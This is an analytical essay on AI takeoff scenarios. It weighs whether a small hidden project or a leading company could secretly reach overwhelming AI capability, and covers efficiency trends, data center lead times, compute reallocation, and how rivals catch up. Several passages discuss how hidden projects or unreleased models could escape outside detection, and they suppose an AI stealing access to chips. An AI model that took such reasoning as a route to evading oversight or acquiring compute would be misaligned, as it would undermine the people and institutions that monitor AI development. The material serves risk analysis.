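The link between compute and ability is real but looser than the scaling laws suggest. GPT-5 was a better model than GPT-4.5 despite its smaller final training run. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions a leading model now takes, and judges that three of them are getting little for it. These cases show only that compute isn't enough. A small hidden project would have to succeed without much compute, which requires either much better algorithms or a different kind of AI.

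Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but some governments easily could. A project can also rent its chips instead of buying them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud providers. In May, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) pointed out that most of the world's AI compute was still outside the frontier developers. Someone with enough money, or an AI that had stolen access, could still find the hardware elsewhere, as Yudkowsky imagined. But it would take far more money than he had in mind in 2008, and the owners of the chips would have to not notice or not care.

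### How fast algorithms reduce the compute needed

Gains in algorithmic efficiency do the most to offset rising training costs. Researchers often multiply algorithmic efficiency by training compute to get "effective compute". If a new method reaches the same ability with half the compute, a developer that adopts it gets twice the effective compute from the same budget.

In a 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected the main estimates of how fast efficiency improves. In 2024, he and his colleagues had estimated a factor of three per year for pretraining. In 2025 they estimated a factor of six, while two other methods in the same study gave 10 and 20. In December 2025, Aaron Scher of MIRI studied catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. His median estimate was a factor of 16 per year, his overall guess was 20, and his highest headline figure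 was 60. Ho's own best guess, which includes later training stages, is a factor of about 10 per year, with an 80% credible interval from 2 to 50.

The range is wide because the data are poor. One common method measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen over the years, but often only a handful of models qualify. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the compute. Compounded over twelve months, that fivefold saving would imply a fall of 5¹², or about 244 million times, in a year. The compute figures also conflict. A fifth of Grok 4's compute is about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more than the table gives for GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5.

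The other method fits a statistical model to compute, ability and time. Ho's version assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which he calls clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho still thinks "several times a year" is a fair estimate because different methods give similar results. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a two- to fivefold gain per year.

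Suppose a project has one hundredth of the leader's compute and never gets more. It matches today's frontier once efficiency has improved a hundredfold. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, this takes

t = ln(100) / ln(r) years.

The last column shows how far the leader's training compute would have grown by then at five times a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Where the figure comes from | Years until the project matches today's frontier | Leader's compute by then |
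|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 | 850 times today's |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 | 63 times |
| 10 times | Ho's guess, 2026 | 2.0 | 25 times |
| 16 times | Scher's median, 2025 | 1.7 | 14 times |
| 60 times | Scher's highest figure, 2025 | 1.1 | 6 times |

A hundredth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost a few million dollars at the same price per operation. If Ho's guess is right, a project with that budget in 2027 could match Grok 4. Training runs that were once among the largest also become common as hardware spreads. According to Epoch AI, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3 in February 2025, and on current trends there will be about 30 such models by early 2027 and over 200 by early 2030.

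### Why matching an old frontier is different from leading

If a small project starts with a hundredth of the leader's compute and never adds more, tenfold yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency would let it reach today's frontier in two years. But the leader uses the better algorithms too. If its compute grows 25-fold in that time, it will have 2,500 times as much effective compute as the small project, up from 100 times.

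To lead today with a hundredth of the compute, the project would need a hundredfold gain in efficiency that nobody else had found. At the rates in the table, this equals between one and four years of progress by the whole field. The project would have to make that progress in secret, with very little compute for experiments, while the leading companies use most of their research compute to look for the same kind of improvement.

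Some improvements also help large projects more than small ones. In one study that Ho describes, researchers compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating to 10²³ gave a factor of more than 20,000, but that scale is five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment. The researchers also estimated yearly progress in pretraining at about 1.5 times at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. Over five years, these rates compound to about 8-fold and nearly 100-fold. A project with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is well above the scales in those experiments, so it would probably get most of the benefit. A project small enough to fit in a basement would get much less.

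A small project also has trouble identifying useful ideas. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Better data, which may account for most of the measured efficiency gains, also costs money. Ho notes that one supplier of training data, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, saves much compute but requires an existing larger model, so a project cannot use it to get past the frontier.

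The catch-up times matter for takeover only if the leading developers agree to stop training larger models, because a small hidden project that was harmless during a race could then become dangerous. The frontier would stand still, and the table would show roughly how long a project a hundredth the leaders' size would need to catch up. The real times might be longer, since progress might slow once the leaders stopped looking for better algorithms.

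### What a large run exposes to outsiders

Under the same assumptions about chip speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would need about 72,000 H100s running for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw roughly 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track the location, power capacity and construction schedule of AI data centers. The largest it knew of in September 2026, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. A new site a tenth that size would still be a large industrial building with its own power connection, and construction would take long enough that someone could spot it before it was finished.

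Chips are easier to hide. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Even the lowest figure is about four times what a training run the size of Grok 4's would need, although the smuggled chips are probably spread among many buyers. This estimate is the best evidence that frontier-scale spending can be hidden.

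Outsiders did detect the smuggling, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* compared customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, so over $3 billion of equipment was missing from Malaysia's records. The analysis appeared in September 2026, months after the shipments, and does not show where the chips ended up or what anyone trained on them. Evidence like this could expose a project that takes years to prepare, but it would come too late to warn of a takeoff that lasts a few months.

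Staffing also makes a project harder to hide, because former colleagues are likely to notice when hundreds of researchers stop publishing or all move to the same employer. A government program could conceal this better than a company could, as wartime weapons projects did.

A project a hundredth of this size needs about 700 chips and one megawatt, which fits in an ordinary commercial building or a rented corner of someone else's data center. Satellite images and customs records would almost certainly miss it, so the case against a small project has to rest on what it can achieve with so little compute.

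### A different kind of AI that needs little compute

Byrnes (2025) makes the strongest recent case for the small project in *Foom & Doom 1*, subtitled "Brain in a box in a basement". He accepts nearly everything above about language models but argues that it doesn't matter, because they will never become superintelligent and a different, brain-like method will.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a mostly uniform learning algorithm, simple enough for a small genome to specify. Humans used it, without any redesign, to invent farming, science and computers. Neuroscientists don't yet know how it works, so at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered. Byrnes guesses that it could reach human level, at human speed, after training on a single consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language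 models in 2022. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of people and groups could train a superintelligence.

Byrnes also expects very little warning. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, so they became useful early and improve gradually. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero did. Byrnes thinks that anything that could stop such an AI from reaching superintelligence would already have stopped it from using language or doing useful intellectual work, so most of the research would be finished by the time it did something impressive. He estimates that getting from there to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of work and two years or less, possibly a single training run. His argument for a sudden takeoff, unlike Yudkowsky's, doesn't depend on the AI improving itself.

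Critics doubt that the step would be so short. They argue that the first version of a brain-like method would probably be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Only someone with a large cluster could make it useful at first, a year or more before anyone could do so on a gaming chip. Byrnes replies that these early versions would look worse than language models and so attract little notice. Critics also expect developers to combine the new method with language models, making the rise in ability smoother, while Byrnes thinks imitating humans would hold the new method back.

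His two analogies don't settle this. Evolution produced the brain through small changes that each had to be useful, which suggests that partial versions work. But an engineer who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Go programs played as well as skilled amateurs years before they matched the best professionals. If language models are like those earlier programs, as Byrnes has suggested, they would do a large share of human work before the new method arrives, and the world would look very different from the one he expects.

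Training costs favor a surprise less than they seem to. At Ho's rate of ten times a year, ordinary progress would produce a thousandfold saving in three years, though Byrnes expects that saving to come all at once and for human-level ability. By one rough estimate, a human brain does 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation in a lifetime, about as much as GPT-3's training run used. That much compute cost around $200,000 in 2025. Many researchers could already afford it, and nobody has made a brain-like method work. But the failure so far is weak evidence, because the compute has been this cheap for only a few years.

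In July 2026, Byrnes added that language models have had a long series of efficiency gains because they depend on data and compute, and that such gains would not apply to a brain-like AI. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to his later essay on the subject, uses openly documented models to show a more than tenfold saving on one benchmark without distillation or synthetic data. A better optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training) alone accounts for about a factor of two. If ordinary algorithmic work keeps producing gains like these, a new method would probably also need years of such work to reach full efficiency.

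Evidence since 2020 can test only part of Byrnes's argument. Language models have improved greatly since he wrote, which makes it less likely that they will stall. They still haven't met his own standard, which is to found a company and bring it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Trends in training compute provide no evidence about a method that uses little compute. His view therefore remains possible but has little direct support, and how much weight people give it will depend on how simple they think intelligence is.

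Even if a cheap method exists, a small team may not be the first to find it. The large companies have more researchers and far more compute for testing ideas, and they increasingly use their own models to search for new methods. Byrnes expects language models to remain ordinary research tools. If he is wrong, the discovery would most likely happen inside a well-known company.

### Hidden progress inside a known company

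A leading developer only has to hide what its newest model can do, which its compute use won't reveal. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development, equivalent to roughly 850,000 H100s at the end of the year. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take up less than a tenth of that capacity for 100 days, and from the outside it would look like any other experiment. An algorithmic breakthrough wouldn't change the power draw.

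Outsiders' knowledge of unreleased models depends mostly on what companies choose to disclose. In late 2026, OpenAI published a graph of its internal measurements of perplexity, which is pretraining loss in another form, for several models, including an unreleased one. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2, with a further gap to the unreleased model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that publishing the numbers gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

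Perplexity doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, which Mowshowitz considers at least half of the picture. A company could make a reasoning breakthrough like o1's without any change in its models' perplexity. Scores are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on how the developer splits text into fragments, and Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artifact.

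A company can also stop this kind of disclosure whenever it wants. Outside evaluators working inside the company would be a stronger check, because management would have to deceive them or send them away, and either could alert others. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has agreed to allow at least some form of this. The evaluators would learn more if they could see models still in training, because a takeoff that began during training could be well under way before the company had a finished model to show them.

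## How long data centers, power and chips take to supply

A leading company may be able to hide what its newest model can do, but it still needs chips to run the model. How much hardware limits a takeoff depends on how quickly the company can add compute and how much it can do with the compute it already has.

### From an empty site to working chips

The lead time of an expansion is the time from the decision to build until the new chips are running, and it grows with the size of the expansion. A company that wants a thousand chips can rent them within days, but one that wants a million needs new buildings and its own power supply. If several companies want that many, meeting the demand also requires more chip factories.

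Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives estimates for most of these steps. Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026) reports how long construction and grid connection typically take in the US.

| Step | Typical time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rent a few thousand existing chips | Almost none | Epoch AI |
| Buy tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months | Epoch AI |
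| Build the shell of a data center | 18 to 24 months | Lovely |
| Fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network | About 5 months after the roof is finished | Epoch AI |
| Get power from the US grid | 4 years on average | Lovely |
| Build a very large power plant | 2 to 3 years | Epoch AI |
| Upgrade an existing chip factory | About 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years | Epoch AI |

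Many of these steps overlap, because a company can order chips and electrical equipment while builders are still pouring concrete. The total time therefore depends on the slowest step, which in the United States is usually power. A company can avoid the wait for the grid by generating its own electricity, but the largest US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch chose the low end of that range because it expects demand from AI to remove some of the past obstacles.

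Chips have a much longer supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. TSMC produced one to two million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024. It can make more by adding machines to its existing factories, but the machines come largely from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver them. TSMC then has to install them and raise the share of chips that work. Building a new factory takes longer. At TSMC's Arizona plant, construction alone was due to take about three years, and permits can add more time.

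Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Epoch has no separate estimate for either, or for the waiting lists for transformers and gas turbines, and warns that the delays could be worse if it has missed a bottleneck. Memory looks like one, since the chief of SK Hynix, a leading manufacturer, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030. That date is plausible because a chip factory started in 2026 would take until about 2030 to finish, although SK Hynix has a reason to make its customers worry about supply.

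Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the lead time. Longer lead times also delay investment decisions. Investors rarely fund a thousandfold increase at once because the returns are so uncertain, and they prefer to see what one step earns before funding the next. If OpenAI's stock of compute kept growing at its recent rate of 2.2 times a year, it would reach a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Allowing for lead times, Epoch expected it to reach that level around 2035.

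### Sites and spending in late 2026

So far there is little sign of that slowdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI computing clusters from 2019 to early 2025. Each year, the performance of the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold, their power needs doubled and their hardware costs grew 1.9-fold. Performance grew faster than power because each generation of chips does more work per watt. Growth has since sped up. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing about 3.3-fold a year. It rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100s to 1.1 million in July 2026, and five different companies owned the largest site during that time.

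Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with about 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with about 824. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could be wrong.

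The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. That roughly fits the older trend of power doubling every year, which would take the leading cluster from about 300 megawatts in March 2025 to 2,400 in March 2028. Computing capacity may grow more slowly than it has recently. Epoch projects a record of 3.7 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, which would mean capacity had doubled about every ten months since July 2026. But the projection includes only sites where construction has started, so a company that builds very quickly could exceed it.

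Pilz and colleagues extrapolated their trends to mid-2030 and got a leading cluster with two million chips that would cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They thought companies could probably get the money and the chips, and power would be the main constraint. Companies might get around the power constraint by splitting a training run between several sites.

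A lack of money has not held back the buildout yet. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $224 billion on capital investment in 2024 and $413 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 then ranged from $600 billion to $700 billion. Tom's Hardware later put the four companies' plans after their first-quarter results at about $725 billion, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised theirs again in July. These totals include some spending that is not for AI.

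Public opposition is a newer obstacle, and Texas is the clearest example. By August 2026, developers had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts to the state's main grid, according to Walton's *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026). That is several hundred times what the largest AI data center uses, and developers will presumably never build most of these projects. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting for a connection, and the grid operator, ERCOT, delayed its review of the first batch of large requests. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop granting permits to data centers until the audit was done, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting*.

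The regulator resumed reviewing permits in November and soon approved one for a $24 billion SpaceX data center (FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*). ERCOT was still finishing the audit in early December, and KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium when she takes office. The halt on permits lasted about two months. A moratorium could last much longer, and a company can't shorten it by spending more money.

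The audit also shows how little some developers want to disclose. ERCOT asked the developers of more than 400 projects for permission to publish their energy use, water use and location, and by December 3 only six had indicated they would agree.

### How xAI built faster

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, has twice built data centers far faster than is typical. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of work in Memphis, Tennessee, to April 24, 2024. By September 2, the site had 100,000 H100s. xAI used a former Electrolux factory, so it did not have to construct a building shell.

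At Colossus 2, also in Memphis, workers started clearing land next to an existing building in late February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site had 239 megawatts of computing hardware in October 2025, 490 in April 2026 and 946 in June, less than 16 months after clearing began. Reaching that capacity cost about $36 billion.

xAI did not wait for the grid. At Colossus 1, it brought in mobile generators. For Colossus 2, it bought a former power plant a few miles away in Mississippi, where regulators let it run gas turbines for a year without a permit. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* counted seven turbines there with a capacity of about 245 megawatts. Environmental and civil rights groups have taken legal action over the company's generation without permits.

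Other companies could copy these methods, but probably not all at once. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports that Solaris, xAI's main supplier of rented turbines, had committed about 1,140 megawatts, or 67% of its order book, to xAI. A second customer of that size would have to look elsewhere or wait.

The Colossus sites still show that much of the normal lead time is spent waiting for permits, equipment and financing, and that a determined company can shorten the wait. Other large sites have also gone up faster than Epoch once expected. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (early 2026) gave Epoch's range of times from construction to operation as just over one year to about 3.6 years. Epoch originally expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to be finished in late 2029 or 2030, and now projects 2028.

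### Renting and buying what already exists

The quickest way to get a lot of compute is to take over chips that someone else has already installed. Anthropic did this in May 2026, when it rented all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX, which had acquired xAI. The deal would give Anthropic access to more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips "within the month", according to its announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had planned for tenfold annual growth, but that revenue and usage in the first quarter had grown at an 80-fold annual rate (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)).

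Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 276,000 H100s, roughly a sixth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, so the deal helped Anthropic considerably but did not transform its position. It added nothing to the world's supply, because SpaceX gave up the computing power Anthropic gained. A leader can grow this way only while owners are willing to rent, and they may stop if they see they are helping a competitor win.

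Anthropic's other agreements at the time were larger and would take longer to deliver. Amazon was to supply nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and Google and Broadcom were to begin delivering another five gigawatts in 2027. Such deals depend on construction that begins long before the compute arrives.

### A company that wants ten times the compute

Suppose a company has one site with a gigawatt of computing hardware, filled with the same chips as Colossus 2. That is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, and ten times the compute would be about 12 million. The company has no other projects under way when it decides to expand. The table assumes that it can do everything the fastest builders have done, and that it finds a site like Colossus 1 to rent.

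| Time since the decision | What the company can add | Total compute compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | A rented site like Colossus 1 | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | The first one or two stages of a site built as fast as Colossus 2 | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 36 months | The rest of that site, and two or three more the size of Hyperion | 9 to 12 times |

Hyperion can contribute so much because its newer chips should give it twice the compute of Colossus 2 for about the same planned power. Epoch's timeline for it runs from December 2024 to January 2028, about three years. At Colossus 2's cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt, all the new sites would cost $180 billion to $240 billion, a quarter to a third of what the four largest spenders planned for 2026. Newer chips may raise that cost. The company would also need five to six gigawatts of power in three years, but the average US project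 waits four years for a grid connection.

A tenfold increase in three years is therefore feasible for the richest companies. OpenAI's growth of 2.2 times a year would produce about that much, so a tenfold increase requires no AI breakthrough. A real company in 2026 would do better in the first year because it would already have sites under construction. Still, even doubling in a few months would be hard, and a takeoff completed within three months would have to run almost entirely on chips that existed when it began.

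### Moving chips from customers to research

The company can increase its research compute much faster by taking chips away from customers than by building. Suppose it uses half its compute for research and development and half for customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025. Moving half of the customers' chips to research would raise research compute by 50%, and moving all of them would double it. If the company also used all of the rented site for research, its research compute would reach about two and a half times the original level within three months.

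Doubling research compute is a one-time gain, equal to roughly four to eight months of ordinary progress in efficiency if algorithms improve between three- and tenfold a year. But if the company's own AI were good enough to do research, every chip that had been used to answer customers' questions could run copies of it as researchers instead.

A company could enlarge its next training run much more than its total research compute. If final training runs use a tenth of research compute, as one estimate found for OpenAI in 2024, they use about 5% of the company's total compute. The company could then make its next final run about 20 times as large by stopping everything else, without buying more chips. Pilz and colleagues found a similar reserve in individual clusters, with the largest company-owned clusters from 2019 to 2025 consistently having about ten times the performance that the largest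 training runs needed. Epoch AI expected developers to use some of this reserve in ordinary competition, by giving training a larger share of their compute for another year or two.

These transfers have drawbacks. A company that halts its experiments stops testing new ideas, and one that halts its service loses the revenue that pays for its next data center. Customers would also notice. Anthropic's usage limits frustrated its customers in the spring of 2026, when the company was only short of chips. But outsiders might not know why limits had tightened, since growing demand has the same effect. And a company that thought it was months from overwhelming power might not care about next year's revenue.

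### Does hardware supply set the pace?

Lead times put a fairly firm limit on growth through hardware, so an AI should not be expected to multiply its hardware a thousandfold within weeks by ordering more. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI needs no new chips early on, so the evidence on lead times doesn't count against that part of the premise. Reasoning models are an example of large gains without new hardware.

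The buildout makes a software takeoff easier in one respect, because each year of construction adds chips that could run a better algorithm discovered later. An AI company that found a much better algorithm in late 2026 could run it on a site with 14 times the capacity of the largest site in August 2024.

The premise therefore holds for a takeoff driven by software but not for one that needs new hardware early on. Which is realistic depends on whether AI research can keep speeding up when growth in compute for experiments does not, a question for economic models of AI research. If it can't, supply chain lead times set the pace of the takeoff, and the worked example suggests it would take years.

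### Could AI shorten the lead times?

Epoch AI considered the possibility that robots might speed up construction and AI systems might improve the design of projects, and called it very speculative. An AI without a body could speed up some stages much more than others.

An AI could help soonest with paperwork and planning. It could draft permit applications, design electrical systems, schedule contractors and search for unused power or empty factories. The Colossus sites suggest that such efforts can save a year or more at a single site, although xAI relied on money and willing regulators. An AI good at engineering could also help chip factories raise the share of chips that work, which would increase supply without a new building. Some of these gains could plausibly come within a year of having such an AI.

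Software can also get more out of existing chips. Pilz and colleagues assumed that training runs use about 40% of their chips' theoretical performance. Using all of it would multiply effective compute by 2.5. Nobody will reach that, but an AI that got partway there would add effective compute as fast as it could update the software.

The physical steps are harder to speed up. Someone has to build, ship and install ASML's machines and the turbines. Robots could take over this work only after factories had built a great many of them, and those factories have lead times too. Governments can shorten some steps by treating AI as an emergency, as in Epoch's example of an "AI Manhattan Project", but they can also impose moratoriums. If AI halved every lead time in the worked example, the company would have its tenfold increase after 18 months instead of 36. That would be very fast by historical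 standards but still too slow for a takeoff of days to months.

An AI could get computing power faster by renting chips that are already running, as Anthropic did, or by stealing access to them, though the owners could turn the chips off once they noticed.

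## How far rivals trail the leader and how fast models are replaced

An AI company can't quickly get far more computing power than its rivals, but it might not need to if their models are far enough behind. The premise that rivals do not catch up in time depends on how far behind they are and how quickly they catch up.

### How long a leader stays on top

Epoch AI identified the model with the highest ECI score on each day since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest was o1's, at 98 days.

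Epoch counts any model that beats the top score as the new leader, even if the difference is well within the margin of error. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. Epoch recalculates its scores as it adds benchmarks, and by early July GPT-5.5 Pro was back in front by 0.3 points.

The seven-week figure also describes models, and companies often overtake themselves. Grouping Epoch's dates and scores by company gives much longer leads:

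| Company in first place | From | Until | Days | Its leading models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | March 25, 2025 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | December 11, 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | At least the end of June 2026 | 201 or more | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro |

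OpenAI therefore had the best public model for all but about six weeks of this period, so the rapid turnover of models is weaker evidence against a lasting lead than it looks. On the slightly different scores that Epoch used in May 2026, Google would have led for two more weeks that winter.

But OpenAI's lead did not grow. When GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026, it was five points ahead of Anthropic's best public model, or about four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. Anthropic's Fable 5 closed almost the whole gap in under seven weeks. If being ahead in AI already helped a company get further ahead, one that led for most of two years should have pulled away. By November OpenAI was no longer clearly ahead. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had just passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on another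 widely used index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

### How far behind the followers are

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models' weights private and sell access to the models. Other developers publish the weights of some models, so anyone can download and run them. Most of the leading developers that do this are Chinese. These open-weight models are the easiest to measure of those that trail the leader.

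Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best models of any kind on average from January 1 to May 28, 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day in the 2026 period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

The test favors the follower. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark data and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average score gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes almost seven months, so the six-month figure is probably closer to what most people mean by being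 behind.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured the same kind of lag for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. The other used simulated company networks, where the model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The best-known of these networks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model from November 2025, keeping pace with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalling.

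| Follower and measure | Period | Lag behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models on the ECI (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Chinese models on the ECI (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Open-weight models on hacking tasks (AISI) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 on separate hacking tasks (AISI) | June 2026 | 4 months |
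| GLM-5.2 on simulated networks (AISI) | June 2026 | Just under 7 months |

The trend is unclear, since the lag on the ECI grew slightly while the lag in hacking shrank. Over a longer period, open models have come to follow closed ones much more quickly. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used the WeirdML coding benchmark and found that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, though it did not fully match it.

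These figures probably understate how far behind the open models are. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Later testing by AISI and its US counterpart gives some sign that open models have struggled to do so. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks.

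### How followers catch up

Knowing that something can be done helps a rival even before it copies anything. OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, but its announcement showed that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked, and DeepSeek then published a full recipe that other companies could use. If a leader announced nothing, its rivals would not know that its method worked.

People also carry methods from one company to another. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and three years later it became the first company to overtake GPT-4. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed in April 2025, and that summer Meta set up a new laboratory, largely by hiring researchers from its competitors. The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with an ECI score of 154.6, about the same as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. Hiring alone doesn't explain Meta's recovery,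 because it also had an enormous amount of compute, but compute had not been enough to make Llama 4 a success.

In distillation, a follower sends a large number of prompts to the leader's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers are a much richer training signal than RL gives, and the follower does not have to repeat the failed attempts that came before the leader's model. But distillation requires the leader to sell access, and the leader can hide the most useful part of the output, as OpenAI did when it showed o1's users a summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself.

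Theft could be faster than any of these, because someone who copied a model's weights would have the whole model at once. Thieves may also take the knowledge needed to build a model. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems for the benefit of China.

### The accusations against DeepSeek and others

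DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. About a week later, OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. OpenAI did not publish its evidence. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

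DeepSeek's published method can produce strong reasoning without copied examples, so its account is plausible. But the method doesn't show what data DeepSeek used, and base models matter too. What either company has published isn't enough for outsiders to tell whether the account is true.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that people linked to DeepSeek had been getting around its access restrictions to collect outputs. Anthropic then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

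Those numbers come from the accuser, which has a commercial interest in the matter and asked for tighter limits on chip exports to China. Even if the numbers are accurate, the three companies used Claude to very different extents. DeepSeek had trained a set of smaller models on 800,000 of R1's own answers. By comparison, 150,000 exchanges with Claude could have helped DeepSeek but would not explain its position in the field, while 13 million could make a real difference.

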